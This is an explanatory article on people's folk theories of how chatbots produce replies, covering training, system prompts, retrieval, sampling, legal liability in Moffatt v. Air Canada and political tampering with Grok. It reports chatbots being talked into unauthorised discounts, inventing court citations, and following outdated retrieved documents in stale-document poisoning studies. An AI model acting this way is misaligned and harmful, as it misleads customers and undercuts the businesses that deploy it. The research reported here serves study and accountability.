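# What people think makes chatbots behave as they do, and how those beliefs bear on blame, trust and regulation

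## How a chatbot's behaviour is produced, and what a folk theory is

A chatbot is a program that replies to messages in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on a large language model (LLM), which is a very large set of numbers together with the code that uses them. Given some text, the model calculates a probability for each piece of text that might come next. Companies build these models into the products that the public uses, such as a help window on a shop's website, a phone app or a voice on a support line.

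Few users know much about this process, but most have some idea of where the answers come from. Researchers call such an idea a folk theory.

### Folk theories

*Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* (2020) gives French and Hancock's definition of a folk theory as a person's "intuitive, causal explanation about a system" that guides what the person thinks and does with it. The paper also mentions two folk theories of the music service Spotify. In one, Spotify is a social being that watches its listeners and recommends songs accordingly. In the other, it is a computing machine that listeners train, which gives those who believe this a reason to skip songs on purpose.

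Experts hold folk theories too. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, says that "folk" describes the kind of explanation, not the education of the person giving it. A researcher can hold both a technical account and a folk one. Most of Lin's examples are experts' own phrases. "Stochastic parrots" began as shorthand for a wide critique of large models, covering their scale, the sources of their data and the harms of synthetic text. "A blurry JPEG of the Web" was an analogy with file compression. Each became a folk theory once people took it out of its argument and used it as a complete account of what LLMs are.

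*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) points out that a folk theory can be incomplete and still help people predict what a system will do. But chatbots make bad theories easy to keep. If a user guesses why a question failed, rewords it, and gets a better answer by luck, the guess looks confirmed. *It's like a rubber duck that talks back* (2024), a study of people analysing data with Microsoft's Bing Chat, warns that unreliable theories of prompting can build up this way.

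*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative patterns in chatbot replies, concludes that these theories also shape people's judgements of responsibility. Some participants read flattering or authoritative answers as the system's attempt to persuade them, while others insisted that it was only predicting text.

### From training text to a reply

Lin's minimal model of how a chatbot produces a reply is based on four distinctions. They are easiest to understand in the order in which a chatbot is made.

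In the first stage, pretraining, the developer (the company that trains the model) gathers a very large collection of text and has the model repeatedly predict the next piece of it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." Early guesses are close to random. After each one, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's numbers, called weights, and the guesses improve across millions of sentences. The developer's staff choose and filter the text (OpenAI lists hate speech, adult content and spam among what it removes), but they do not decide which patterns end up in the weights and cannot foresee most of them. If many shops in the collection give refunds within thirty days, "thirty days" becomes a likely continuation of a sentence about returns, although no one at the developer considered the matter.

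In post-training, the next stage, people write example answers and rate the model's attempts, and further training shifts the weights towards what the raters preferred. Choosing and filtering the pretraining text also involves human choice, although OpenAI presents post-training as the step that brings it into the model. Lin argues that there is no value-neutral model underneath to recover, and that post-training is not a removable filter. It changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. The developer writes the guidelines and picks the raters, but cannot foresee everything the model will learn from the raters' preferences. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it attributed the chatbot's wordiness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more thorough.

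The weights now stay fixed during ordinary use. The company that offers the model to the public, called the deployer, builds a product around it. The developer and deployer may be the same firm, but usually are not for a help chatbot on a shop's website.

Lin's first distinction is between the training objective and the deployed system. An LLM does learn to predict text, but one can infer rather little from this about what a product can do. Lin cites GeneGPT, a system that connects a language model to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genetics questions, while LLMs without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

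A deployer controls a chatbot most directly through the system prompt, instructions in ordinary language that the product places before the user's message. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an experiment in which Claude ran a small shop in the company's office, includes an excerpt from a real system prompt. It told the model that it owned a vending machine, had to generate profits, would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and should be concise. The excerpt does not mention discounts, and customers persuaded the chatbot to give many. A deployer can rewrite a prompt in minutes but cannot list every situation in advance, and the model follows its trained habits in situations the prompt does not cover.

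Most commercial chatbots also use retrieval and tools. With retrieval, the product searches a collection of documents and pastes what it finds into the text the model receives. Tools let the chatbot take actions such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. The deployer chooses the documents, the search method and the permissions. Other people also affect the chatbot's behaviour, such as the employee who maintains the returns page and may not know that the chatbot uses it.

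Lin distinguishes three kinds of memory. Some information is in the weights, as a lossy compression of the training text. Some is in the context, which is everything the model receives for the current reply, including the conversation so far. The rest is in outside storage, such as customer records, policy pages and logs, and affects a reply only when the product copies it into the context. A customer who corrects a chatbot changes the context of one conversation, and a shop that corrects its returns page changes outside storage, but neither correction changes the weights.

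The model supplies probabilities, and a sampling procedure draws from them to produce text one piece at a time. Lin's distinction between the learned distribution and the single sample applies here, since each reply is one draw and another draw from the same probabilities may read differently. The developer or deployer controls how often less likely pieces are drawn, through a setting called temperature. Answers to the same question still vary in practice at temperature zero, where the system always takes the likeliest piece. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to server load. The server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, which changes the rounding. Two customers who ask the same question can therefore get different answers depending on how busy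 the server is.

Output filters, the last step, are separate programs that check a reply and may block or replace it. Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with publicly available weights. Its official app interrupts or overwrites replies on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, but some of the censorship is in the weights themselves, which outside groups have reduced by training the model further. Filters catch what their designers anticipated, so one that looks for dangerous or abusive text will let through a false promise of a refund.

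Lin's remaining distinction, between competence and agency, applies to the finished product. A chatbot may be competent at handling returns, meaning that it produces suitable replies and actions, but this does not show that it wants anything. Lin says without qualification that current systems lack unified beliefs and intentions, but concedes in the paper's conclusion that the minimal model does not settle whether LLMs have agency.

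### One wrong promise, four origins

In an invented example, an online lamp shop gives only store credit for returns. Before buying a lamp, a customer asks the shop's chatbot what happens if it does not suit the room. The chatbot replies, "You can return it within 30 days for a full refund." The customer buys the lamp and returns it after a week, but the shop refuses to refund the money.

That sentence could have come from an old document. Perhaps the shop gave refunds until last year and left the old page online. Search systems are bad at detecting this. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". A search that ranks pages by closeness of meaning scores the two versions almost equally. Once the old page is in the context, models tend to follow it. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in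 *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where the right answer had changed. For each model, they counted only the questions it answered correctly without help, then showed it one outdated document. Llama's answers became wrong 30% of the time and Qwen's 37%. When the prompt also told the model to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Newer models are affected too. A single old document made 74 of 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5 wrong.

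The lamp shop's risk is probably higher than those figures suggest. The models in the experiment had already learned the right answer in training, but no model learns a small shop's current returns policy that way, so it has no prior knowledge to counter the old page. "Follow the documents" is also an instruction that a careful deployer would write. Stating when the old rule stopped applying does help. Given that information, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 test cases, while dates alone made little difference.

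The promise could also have come from the system prompt. Someone at the shop may have written "reassure customers and help them complete their purchase" without thinking about refunds. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) found that instructions about an agent's manner can affect its refund decisions. Four models handled simulated returns under Amazon's published policy, in 400 scenarios that each depended on an ambiguous clause. In all four models, agents with a "very helpful" persona denied the fewest refunds and agents with a "direct" persona denied the most. The effect was modest, and agents that didn't deny a refund sometimes handed the case to a human employee instead of granting it.

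A third possibility is a habit from post-training. In the December instalment of *Project Vend* (2025), an experiment in which a model ran a shop, Anthropic gave the shopkeeper a manager, a second copy of the same model with orders to enforce financial discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them. Both agents were lenient despite their different instructions, as one would expect if the leniency came from the weights they shared. Anthropic attributes it to "their training to be helpful", but this remains a suspicion because the company did not run the shop on a version of the model without that training. Better prompts later reduced the giveaways, although the staff had also grown tired of asking for deals.

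Training can also cause a simpler error. The model may ignore the shop's page and answer from what it learned in training about what shops usually do. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) lists this error as "parametric overreliance".

Finally, a chatbot's behaviour depends partly on chance. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task, including simulated customer service, with the temperature at zero wherever the model allowed it. Every model sometimes failed a task that it had completed on another run. In the customer-service tasks, wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach of the rules, though recent models committed fewer breaches overall. Borkakoty and colleagues found similar instability. Two runs of the same model reached the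 same decision between 28.6% and 69.5% of the time, depending on the model. All four models agreed in only 4.2% of scenarios, a lower figure partly because four models are less likely to all agree than two runs are to match. The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous cases, on which human annotators also disagreed, so the decisions of a shop's chatbot should vary less if the shop has a flat "store credit only" rule.

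The customer's screenshot would look the same in all four cases. To tell the cases apart, someone has to change one thing at a time and ask the chatbot again.

| Suspected origin | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Old document | Remove the page from the search collection | The promise vanishes or becomes rare |
| System prompt | Delete the line, keep the documents | The promise vanishes or becomes rare |
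| Habit from training | Keep prompt and documents, swap the model | The new model seldom makes the promise, while the old one makes it under many different prompts |
| Chance in sampling | Nothing; ask a hundred times | The promise turns up only now and then |

Engineers have begun to automate these checks. The method in *TRACE* (2026) starts from the difference between what the user expected and what the chatbot produced, then works backwards through tool outputs, retrieved documents and the system prompt to the user's question. One of the scoring methods in *Tokengeist* (2026) removes a source from the context and measures how much less likely the reply becomes. Deletion can test the influence of anything in the context, but not of a habit in the weights, because there is no passage to remove. Only a developer can check for such a habit by comparing versions of the model from before and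 after post-training.

Asking the chatbot why it promised a refund is a weak test, because its explanation is also generated text and needs checking with the same kind of experiment. In *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), researchers test a model's statement about what information it used by removing that information and seeing whether the answer changes. They then train models on the results to make such statements more accurate.

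Often the behaviour will have more than one cause. Suppose the promise appears in 60 of 100 trials when the old page and the cheerful prompt are both in place, in 5 when the page is removed, and in 8 when the prompt is rewritten. The high rate then depends on both. Chance never fully explains a reply either, because sampling only picks among replies to which the weights and context have already given some probability. If the chatbot makes the false promise in 3% of conversations and the shop has 10,000 conversations a week, about 300 customers a week will receive it, though no one can predict which ones.

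### Cause, blame, liability and accountability

What produced the sentence and who should pay are separate questions, though they are easily confused. A cause is anything without which the promise would not have appeared. The customer's question is a cause, and the forgotten web page may be one too. Blame is a moral judgement that someone is at fault, and it usually depends on what that person could have known and done. Liability is a legal duty to pay or to put the harm right. Accountability is the duty to explain a behaviour to the people it affects and to answer for it.

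*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt booked flights after a grandmother's death, relying on a statement by the airline's chatbot that passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Another page on the airline's website said the opposite. To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance caused a loss. The tribunal found all of this proved and awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

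The tribunal did so without learning what caused the chatbot's error. Air Canada gave no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the tribunal held that it made no difference whether a statement came from a chatbot or a static page. Lin cites the case as one in which the operators of the deployed system were held accountable, which is liability in the terms above. The airline admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and had to pay, but it never had to explain why the chatbot produced them.

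The lamp shop could be in much the same position. It might owe the customer money even though the developer's training caused the promise and no one at the shop did anything most people would blame them for. An explanation would have to come from the shop, which has the prompt, the documents and perhaps the logs, or from the developer, which has the weights and the training records. The customer has only a screenshot and so has to rely on a theory of why the chatbot made the promise.

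Four such theories matter here. On the lookup-and-rules theory, a chatbot retrieves stored answers or follows instructions that programmers wrote, so a false promise means that someone entered a wrong answer or instruction. On the hidden-controller theory, a person or company behind the chatbot decides what it says, so the shop wanted the customer to believe the promise of a refund. On the mind theory, the chatbot has intentions, feelings or a self of its own, so it lied or meant to be kind. On the training account, the engineers' explanation, the promise came from numbers that training adjusted and from the product around them, and quite possibly no one wrote it, wanted it or expected it.

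## The belief that a chatbot looks up answers or follows written rules

Between 1 and 6 August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a Washington think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults online what happens when someone asks ChatGPT a question. The largest group, 45%, said it looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background writes each reply. Only 28% picked word prediction, the answer closest to the training account. So about two thirds chose some version of the lookup-and-rules theory.

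Searchlight's own analysis concentrated on attitudes, but it released the full dataset, and a blog post, *How do people think AI works?* (2026), gives more of the results. Regular users did no better than anyone else, with 27% answering correctly and 44% choosing the database. On a companion question about how these systems learn to write, 39% of respondents said that they read huge amounts of text, 33% that programmers wrote down rules for writing, and 23% that people typed in answers to millions of questions. Older respondents tended to choose the programmers' rules, and the youngest were the most likely to be right. Most respondents (86%) knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text, so people seem to learn what a chatbot does without learning much about how it works.

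### How far to trust the 45%

That figure is weak evidence because it comes from one question with four fixed answers. The four shares add up to 100%, so they include no "don't know" responses, yet 42% of the respondents had never used a chatbot. Many of them must have guessed. If everyone had guessed at random, about 25% would have chosen the correct answer, close to the 28% who did, but far more than 6% would have chosen the human writer.

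The wording is a bigger problem, because "database" was the only option that involved looking anything up, and many chatbots now search the web before they reply. Someone who has watched a chatbot list the pages it is consulting could reasonably have chosen it. The 45% therefore mixes people who wrongly think finished answers sit inside ChatGPT with people who are partly right, because they are describing a search tool they have seen working. There is no way to separate the two groups afterwards.

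A quiz in a more recent experiment avoids this confusion. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested a browser tool that lets people without AI training look inside a language model. In one quiz question, a chatbot that "cannot search the web or use other lookup tools" gives a correct answer, and participants choose what the model did. The three wrong options are all forms of the lookup-and-rules theory: the model found the answer in an internal database, returned the answer saved beside the closest stored question, or applied memorised facts and rules.

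Sixty-one people took the quiz after a guided session with either PatchLens or an older teaching tool. All had expressed at least moderate interest in how generative AI works, and 52 used it several times a week or more. The PatchLens group got 57% of the quiz right and the other group 67%. The difference between producing an answer and retrieving one was among the PatchLens group's three lowest-scoring topics. Only one question covered that topic, and nobody took the quiz before the session, so the result can't show how much either tool taught. Still, the distinction gave these interested people trouble right after a lesson, even with web search explicitly ruled out.

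No later poll repeats Searchlight's question exactly. The nearest is in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025. Of these, 41.5% at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", and a third disagreed. Respondents had just read a description of generative AI as a tool that learns patterns from existing data, so those who agreed did so despite being told that it learns. But "what humans tell them" could mean a programmer's rules or a user's request, and someone who has asked for a poem and received one might agree in the second sense.

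Other large surveys have covered different questions. In *What do Americans think AI is?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 adults which technology first came to mind at the mention of AI. About three in ten named chatbots and only 3% named search engines. This shows what people associate with the word "AI", but someone who thinks of ChatGPT first may still believe that it works like Google. In Britain, Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, asked 2,002 adults how they use chatbots, how far they trust them and how human they find them, but not where they think the answers come from. Searchlight's poll therefore still provides the best available figure, though only for the United States in mid-2025. It supports the claim that the lookup-and-rules theory was the most common view among Americans, but the exact share is much less certain.

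### What people picture

Interviews give a better idea of what people mean by "looking it up". In *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 ChatGPT users and collected drawings of what happens to a message after the user sends it. Eight described what the researchers call a "super searcher", which breaks the message into keywords, searches the internet or a database taken from it, and combines the results into a reply. Four described little more than an input and an output, with "some kinds of magic" between them, in one participant's words. Six gave an account close to the engineers' own, in which a single trained model produces the reply word by word. The researchers label this account "stochastic parrot", and everyone who gave it had a technical background.

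The eight participants who thought ChatGPT searches for answers often believed that more than a search was involved. One imagined rules that match keywords to databases, another assumed that humans help to produce the replies, and a third thought that ChatGPT's knowledge includes other users' conversations. Searchlight made people choose between a database, a script and a human writer, but some of these participants combined a search with rules or human help.

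Some participants applied the same belief to their own messages. They thought ChatGPT uses a person's reactions to mark which answers were good, so that it can give those answers again to the next person who asks something similar. On this view, nothing a user types becomes part of a later reply, and one participant could not see how a zip code in a prompt might affect future answers. But companies do train models on users' conversations, and models sometimes reproduce pieces of their training text. Another participant had typed a classmate's name into a coding assistant, and it filled in the classmate's school ID number.

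Two other interview studies found the same belief. The American women interviewed for *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, and they often assumed that the system rephrased online sources or searched databases. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people recruited from a London university use Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's web browser. The participants most commonly thought of it as a search engine that summarises its results. Both samples were small, and the London one was mostly young women, but the studies agree with the poll about which belief is most common.

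For *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) ran focus groups with laypeople to study how people form such beliefs. Participants built their theories from their own experience of using a chatbot, analogies with familiar objects, and terms they had heard, such as "machine learning".

Several things could lead people to believe that a chatbot looks up answers or follows written rules. The word "learning" may remind them of school and suggest storing facts to recall later. Using a chatbot doesn't correct this, because a user who asks for the capital of Australia would see "Canberra" whether the program had retrieved the word or generated it. Chatbots also resemble search engines, which have a box for typing questions too. Copilot encouraged the comparison by displaying messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho" while it worked. The London participants applied other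 ideas from web search to Copilot. They widely agreed that it chooses information by popularity, though some meant the top-ranked pages, others the most visited pages, and others whatever its sources repeated most often.

### Why the theory is reasonable

For most of the history of chatbots, the belief that they looked up answers or followed written rules was true. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s, scanned each message for keywords. Each keyword had rules for taking the user's sentence apart and templates for building a reply, so that "I am sad" might produce "How long have you been sad?" If ELIZA found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on." Later customer-service bots used more elaborate versions of the same idea. Their designers listed likely questions and wrote an approved reply to each. The explainer video used in *Presenting Large Language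 Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) contrasts earlier chatbots, "hard-coded to output text following strict rules", with current models that learn from text.

Suppose the lamp shop from the earlier example had bought a bot of that older kind, and it had promised a customer a full refund. An employee could open the bot's file, find the reply attached to the word "return", perhaps see who had typed it, and correct it in a minute. The lookup-and-rules theory would fully explain the promise. People who learned about chatbots from such products and have not read about them since have no particular reason to give up the theory.

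Chatbots built on the new models also keep much of the old design, including lookup and written rules. The technical primer in *Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on chatbots and mental illness, lists retrieval, content filters and "rule-based instructions" in a hidden system prompt. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents on how their models should behave. In *User experiences of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Search*, the UK communications regulator Ofcom gives ChatGPT as an example of a search chatbot that answers questions "using selected sources". Seymour and colleagues call their participants' search-engine picture "surprisingly close" to how Copilot works, since Copilot searches Bing and passes the results to the model.

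For some failures, then, the lookup theory is more useful. If the lamp shop's chatbot relies on an outdated returns page, an employee who thinks it looked the answer up will check the pages and find the cause, while one who has learned only that chatbots predict the next word may not think to check anything.

Another version of the theory applies to the model itself, without any search tool. Lin calls "LLMs just memorize the training data" a common misconception but grants that it is partly true, because models do repeat some passages word for word. He argues that people who believe it err in opposite directions, treating all output as copied text while overlooking the real risk that someone will deliberately extract memorised passages.

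*Representation in large language models* (2025) treats as a serious philosophical hypothesis the idea that a model is a look-up table, filled in by training, from which replies are drawn partly at random. Saying that a model "just" combines words according to their statistics does not refute this hypothesis, because it describes the task without explaining how the model performs it. The paper uses multiplication to show what would count as evidence against the hypothesis. A table of every product up to 12 × 12 does not contain the answer to 13 × 12, so a system that reliably answers such questions must be doing something besides looking up entries.

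The simplest version of this belief, that a chatbot retrieves stored replies, does not easily explain how a model can continue a novel sentence that has no correct answer. One person who tried PatchLens typed, "Cats are made up of small mice. Dogs are made up of small", for the model to finish. It is very unlikely that anyone had stored a reply to that. A program that only retrieved replies would have nothing to return, whereas a language model calculates probabilities for the next word after any text. The example shows that the model can respond without a stored reply, though it does not by itself show that the model has learned anything general.

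A chatbot's written rules don't work like the rules in an ordinary program, which take effect every time their conditions hold. An instruction in a system prompt is part of the text the model continues, and it makes some replies more likely. When Ahmed and colleagues told models to follow an outdated document, wrong answers became much more common, but the models still went against the instruction in at least a quarter of cases. Published guidelines affect replies less directly, because a company mostly uses them to decide which answers to reward in training. A guideline that the chatbot should never invent sources describes the company's aim, and the chatbot may still invent them.

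### A court case that nobody stored

Invented citations are the clearest counterexample. Suppose the lamp customer, still without a refund, asks a chatbot with no search tool for a court decision about a shop that broke a promise on returns. The chatbot offers *Marsh v. Dunmore Lighting* (2014), with a summary in which the customer wins. No such case exists (the name is made up for this example).

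On the training account, the model produces the invented citation one piece of text at a time. Its training text contained many case citations, so it has learned their form. After a surname and "v." it gives a high probability to a company's name, and since the question was about lamps, a lighting company is a likely choice. A year in brackets usually follows, then a summary in which, given the question, the customer probably wins. Each piece is likely given the pieces before it, but the model never checks whether the case exists. It would cite a famous real case by the same process, but the likely continuation would also be the true one, because the training text repeated that case's name, year and outcome together many times.

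Someone who believes that a chatbot looks up answers can find ways to explain away evidence against that belief. The quiz by Lincroft and colleagues includes a question about this situation, and its three wrong answers are the explanations such a person might try.

The first suggestion, that the model retrieved the wrong entry from its database, fails because no database of cases contains *Marsh v. Dunmore Lighting*. Another is that the model repeated an error from a web page. This does happen with false claims that circulate widely, and in principle the developer could check by searching the training text for the case's name. If the name appears nowhere, the model did not get the case from a mistaken page. The last suggestion is a temporary glitch, but nothing malfunctioned, since the model produced this answer the same way it produces correct ones. If the customer asks whether it is sure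 and it answers "99% sure", that percentage is generated text as well. Another of the quiz questions illustrates this with a model that says it is 99% sure the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin.

A search tool reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), a jigsaw puzzle with information cards for teaching the public about AI, includes a card headed "ChatGPT is not a database". According to the card, the model cannot find an answer again after training, and its output may not match the results of an outside search.

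In a study by Seymour and colleagues, Copilot was asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme. It gave a plausible list and cited a page connected with an NHS trust. The participant took the page to be reliable until the interviewer asked what it was about. It described "Sage and Thyme", a mnemonic for structuring conversations with people in distress. Copilot had looked up a real page, but the page had nothing to do with the herb, so the list of drawbacks must have come from somewhere else. The researchers found that spurious citations looked just as plausible as errors in the text of an answer. In most cases, though, the mere presence of a citation was enough to make participants feel no need to investigate further.

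People who know that chatbots make mistakes can still believe that these systems look up answers, since databases contain mistakes too. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, report that 70% of 1,503 American adults thought in May 2025 that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. One respondent always checked the results after receiving "references that didn't exist". Another saw no need to check, "because it has access to the entire internet". In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 67.6% rejected the idea that AI connected to the internet never makes things up. This need not contradict Searchlight's 45% or indicate a rapid improvement in two months, since people can know from the news or from experience that chatbots invent things without having any idea how a machine that looks up answers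 could do so.

Others may not have noticed a chatbot inventing things, because an invented court case looks like a real one to someone who does not check it. YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding* found that one in nine Britons who use AI daily to find facts said they had never encountered a hallucination, the usual term for a confident falsehood from a chatbot.

### Searching for the faulty line

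According to the lookup-and-rules theory, every false answer comes from a human mistake. Someone typed the wrong figure, wrote a bad rule or forgot to delete an old page, and that person or their employer is to blame. The chatbot is no more at fault than a filing cabinet with the wrong letter in it. The theory is attractive because it identifies people who can be questioned and an error they can fix. It is also partly right, because when the lamp shop's false promise comes from an outdated page, somebody was responsible for that page.

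People who think a chatbot looks up answers can also attribute its errors to the user, since a bad query would bring up the wrong record. The participants Seymour and colleagues observed often blamed themselves when Copilot didn't return what they wanted, thinking that a more specific or careful prompt would have worked. Sometimes it would have, but no rewording guarantees that an answer is true. A customer who believes otherwise may take the blame for a chatbot's wrong answer when the shop is responsible for it.

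Some people who believe a chatbot only does what humans tell it still hold it responsible for what it does. In Eom and colleagues' survey, 41.5% agreed that generative AI can only do what humans tell it, and 65.3% at least somewhat agreed that it "should be held responsible for the consequences of its decisions". At least 7% of the sample, and possibly far more, must therefore have agreed with both statements. Some of these respondents may have meant that the companies should be held responsible, but their answers do not show whether they did.

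A bigger problem is that the theory can send people looking for an error that no one wrote. Suppose the lamp shop's manager believes it and looks for whoever promised refunds. The manager searches every document that the chatbot can reach for "30 days" and "full refund" and finds only the correct policy, store credit. The system prompt does not mention refunds. It tells the chatbot to be warm and helpful, which no one would call an error. In the logs, most customers who asked about returns received the right answer. The manager finds no fault in any single part because the promise arose from their combination, along with tendencies that the model acquired in training and some chance in the sampling.

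Neither the manager nor the company that trained the model can look through its weights for the missing line, because training adjusted billions of numbers together and no single one of them holds a sentence about returns. A developer could search the training text and might find pages from thousands of shops that give refunds within thirty days. All of those pages could be accurate, since each shop was describing its own policy and none wrote anything false about the lamp shop.

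Researchers can come closer to locating a fact inside a model with methods such as activation patching, which Lincroft and colleagues built into PatchLens. The method takes three runs of the model. In the first, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". In the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third, the researcher gives it the Colosseum sentence again but replaces its internal state at one word and one layer of processing with the state from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", the inserted state carried enough information to change the answer.

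So a model's knowledge can be located, at least partly. But the researcher has found a list of numbers that the model calculated while processing one sentence. Nobody wrote those numbers, so there is no author to blame for them. The method also requires access to the inside of the model, which a shop that rents a chatbot from another company does not usually have.

Failing to find the line does not prove the theory wrong to the person searching. The manager may decide that someone deleted it, that it sits in a part of the system the supplier won't show, or that the chatbot had a bad day. Computing experience seems to affect which explanation people choose. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Rapp and colleagues on how people react to nonsensical replies. Users with a background in computer science or long experience of chatbots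 treated such a reply as an error and carried on, while novices thought the model had done it on its own and found it uncanny.

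## The belief that someone behind the chatbot decides what it says

A shop manager who can't find the faulty line and suspects that someone has hidden it is close to believing that a hidden controller decides what the chatbot says. In one version of this theory, a human types the replies. In another, a company or its owner dictates the chatbot's views. In a third, a company prevents the model from giving the neutral or truthful answers it would otherwise give.

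Only 6% of respondents in Searchlight's poll chose the answer that a human types the replies. Using a chatbot gives people reason to doubt this, since no typist could write a page in seconds for everyone who asks. Interviews and press reports mostly concern the other two versions of the belief, which are harder to dismiss.

### How people voice the theory

Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, showed 28 non-experts seven invented conversations in which a chatbot behaved badly, and asked what they thought of each. In every scenario some participants blamed a human, usually the user but sometimes the programmer. One attributed interests to the chatbot itself but traced them to a person, saying it was "looking out for its best interests" and that this "would come from whoever programmed it". Even some participants who never used chatbots or knew little about AI blamed programmers,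 while more experienced users often faulted the person in the conversation for a poor prompt. Another participant described the chatbot as being prevented from speaking, saying that there were things chatbots "cannot talk about" and that this could be "a form of censorship".

Participants blamed the programmer and the user least when the chatbot gave absurd advice on writing a paper. Many thought the chatbot was broken or hacked. When it won three coin tosses in a row and the user owed a donation, some suspected programmers who wanted money. People may therefore be quicker to conclude that a person controls the chatbot when a bad reply would benefit someone. The evidence is thin because the sample was small and one analyst coded all the interviews. Few conservatives took part, which is a serious gap because many accusations of hidden control are about political bias.

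The 34 mostly young participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* compared a manipulative reply with a neutral one in each of 11 scenarios. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 participants held the company responsible, 8 held the model responsible and 2 held the user responsible. When a chatbot supplied dubious academic references, 13 held the model responsible and 11 the company. Everyone saw both scenarios, so at least 11 people who held the company responsible for the false counsellor did not hold it responsible for the references.

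Participant P25 used several theories in a single interview. P25 said the model that gave false references was "hallucinating", but also that it was making things up "to look authoritative", which credits it with a motive. P25 expected advertising in chatbot replies as "part of the business model", called a flattering chatbot a "sycophant", and thought users who "just blindly trust" it share the responsibility. These statements are compatible, since a company can want sales while its model produces false references that nobody wanted. Other participants accepted that the model had no inner states but still described its replies in terms of care or disappointment.

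The interviewers asked whether each reply was manipulative, and defined the term when a participant saw nothing wrong, so they probably heard more about motives than they would have in ordinary conversation. Still, P25's answers suggest that someone who picks "database" or "prediction" in a poll may also believe that the company steers the chatbot's replies.

### Interventions that did happen

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, provides the best evidence for this belief. It replies publicly to users of Musk's social network, X, so many people see its failures. In February 2025, users found that its system prompt stopped it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as spreaders of misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without approval.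 Babuschkin did not name the employee, but said they had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture.

On 14 May, Grok began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject on which Musk often posts. Users had asked about video games, baseball and the renaming of a streaming service, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025). Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got a reply on the same subject. Chatbot replies normally vary, but these kept making nearly identical points, so Golbeck concluded that someone had "hard-coded" them.

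xAI explained the replies almost two days after the change. It said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic", in breach of the company's policies and values. The company said an employee was responsible but, as *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* notes, did not identify the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and, according to SpaceDaily, to set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), published before this explanation, ran under the line "Large language models are reflections of the people who program them." That was largely right about those few hours, since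 a person had written the instruction that produced the replies.

Around the 4 July weekend in 2025, xAI gave Grok new public instructions to assume that viewpoints from the media "are biased" and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were substantiated (Fortune, 2025). On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that the company removed the "politically incorrect" directive the same day.

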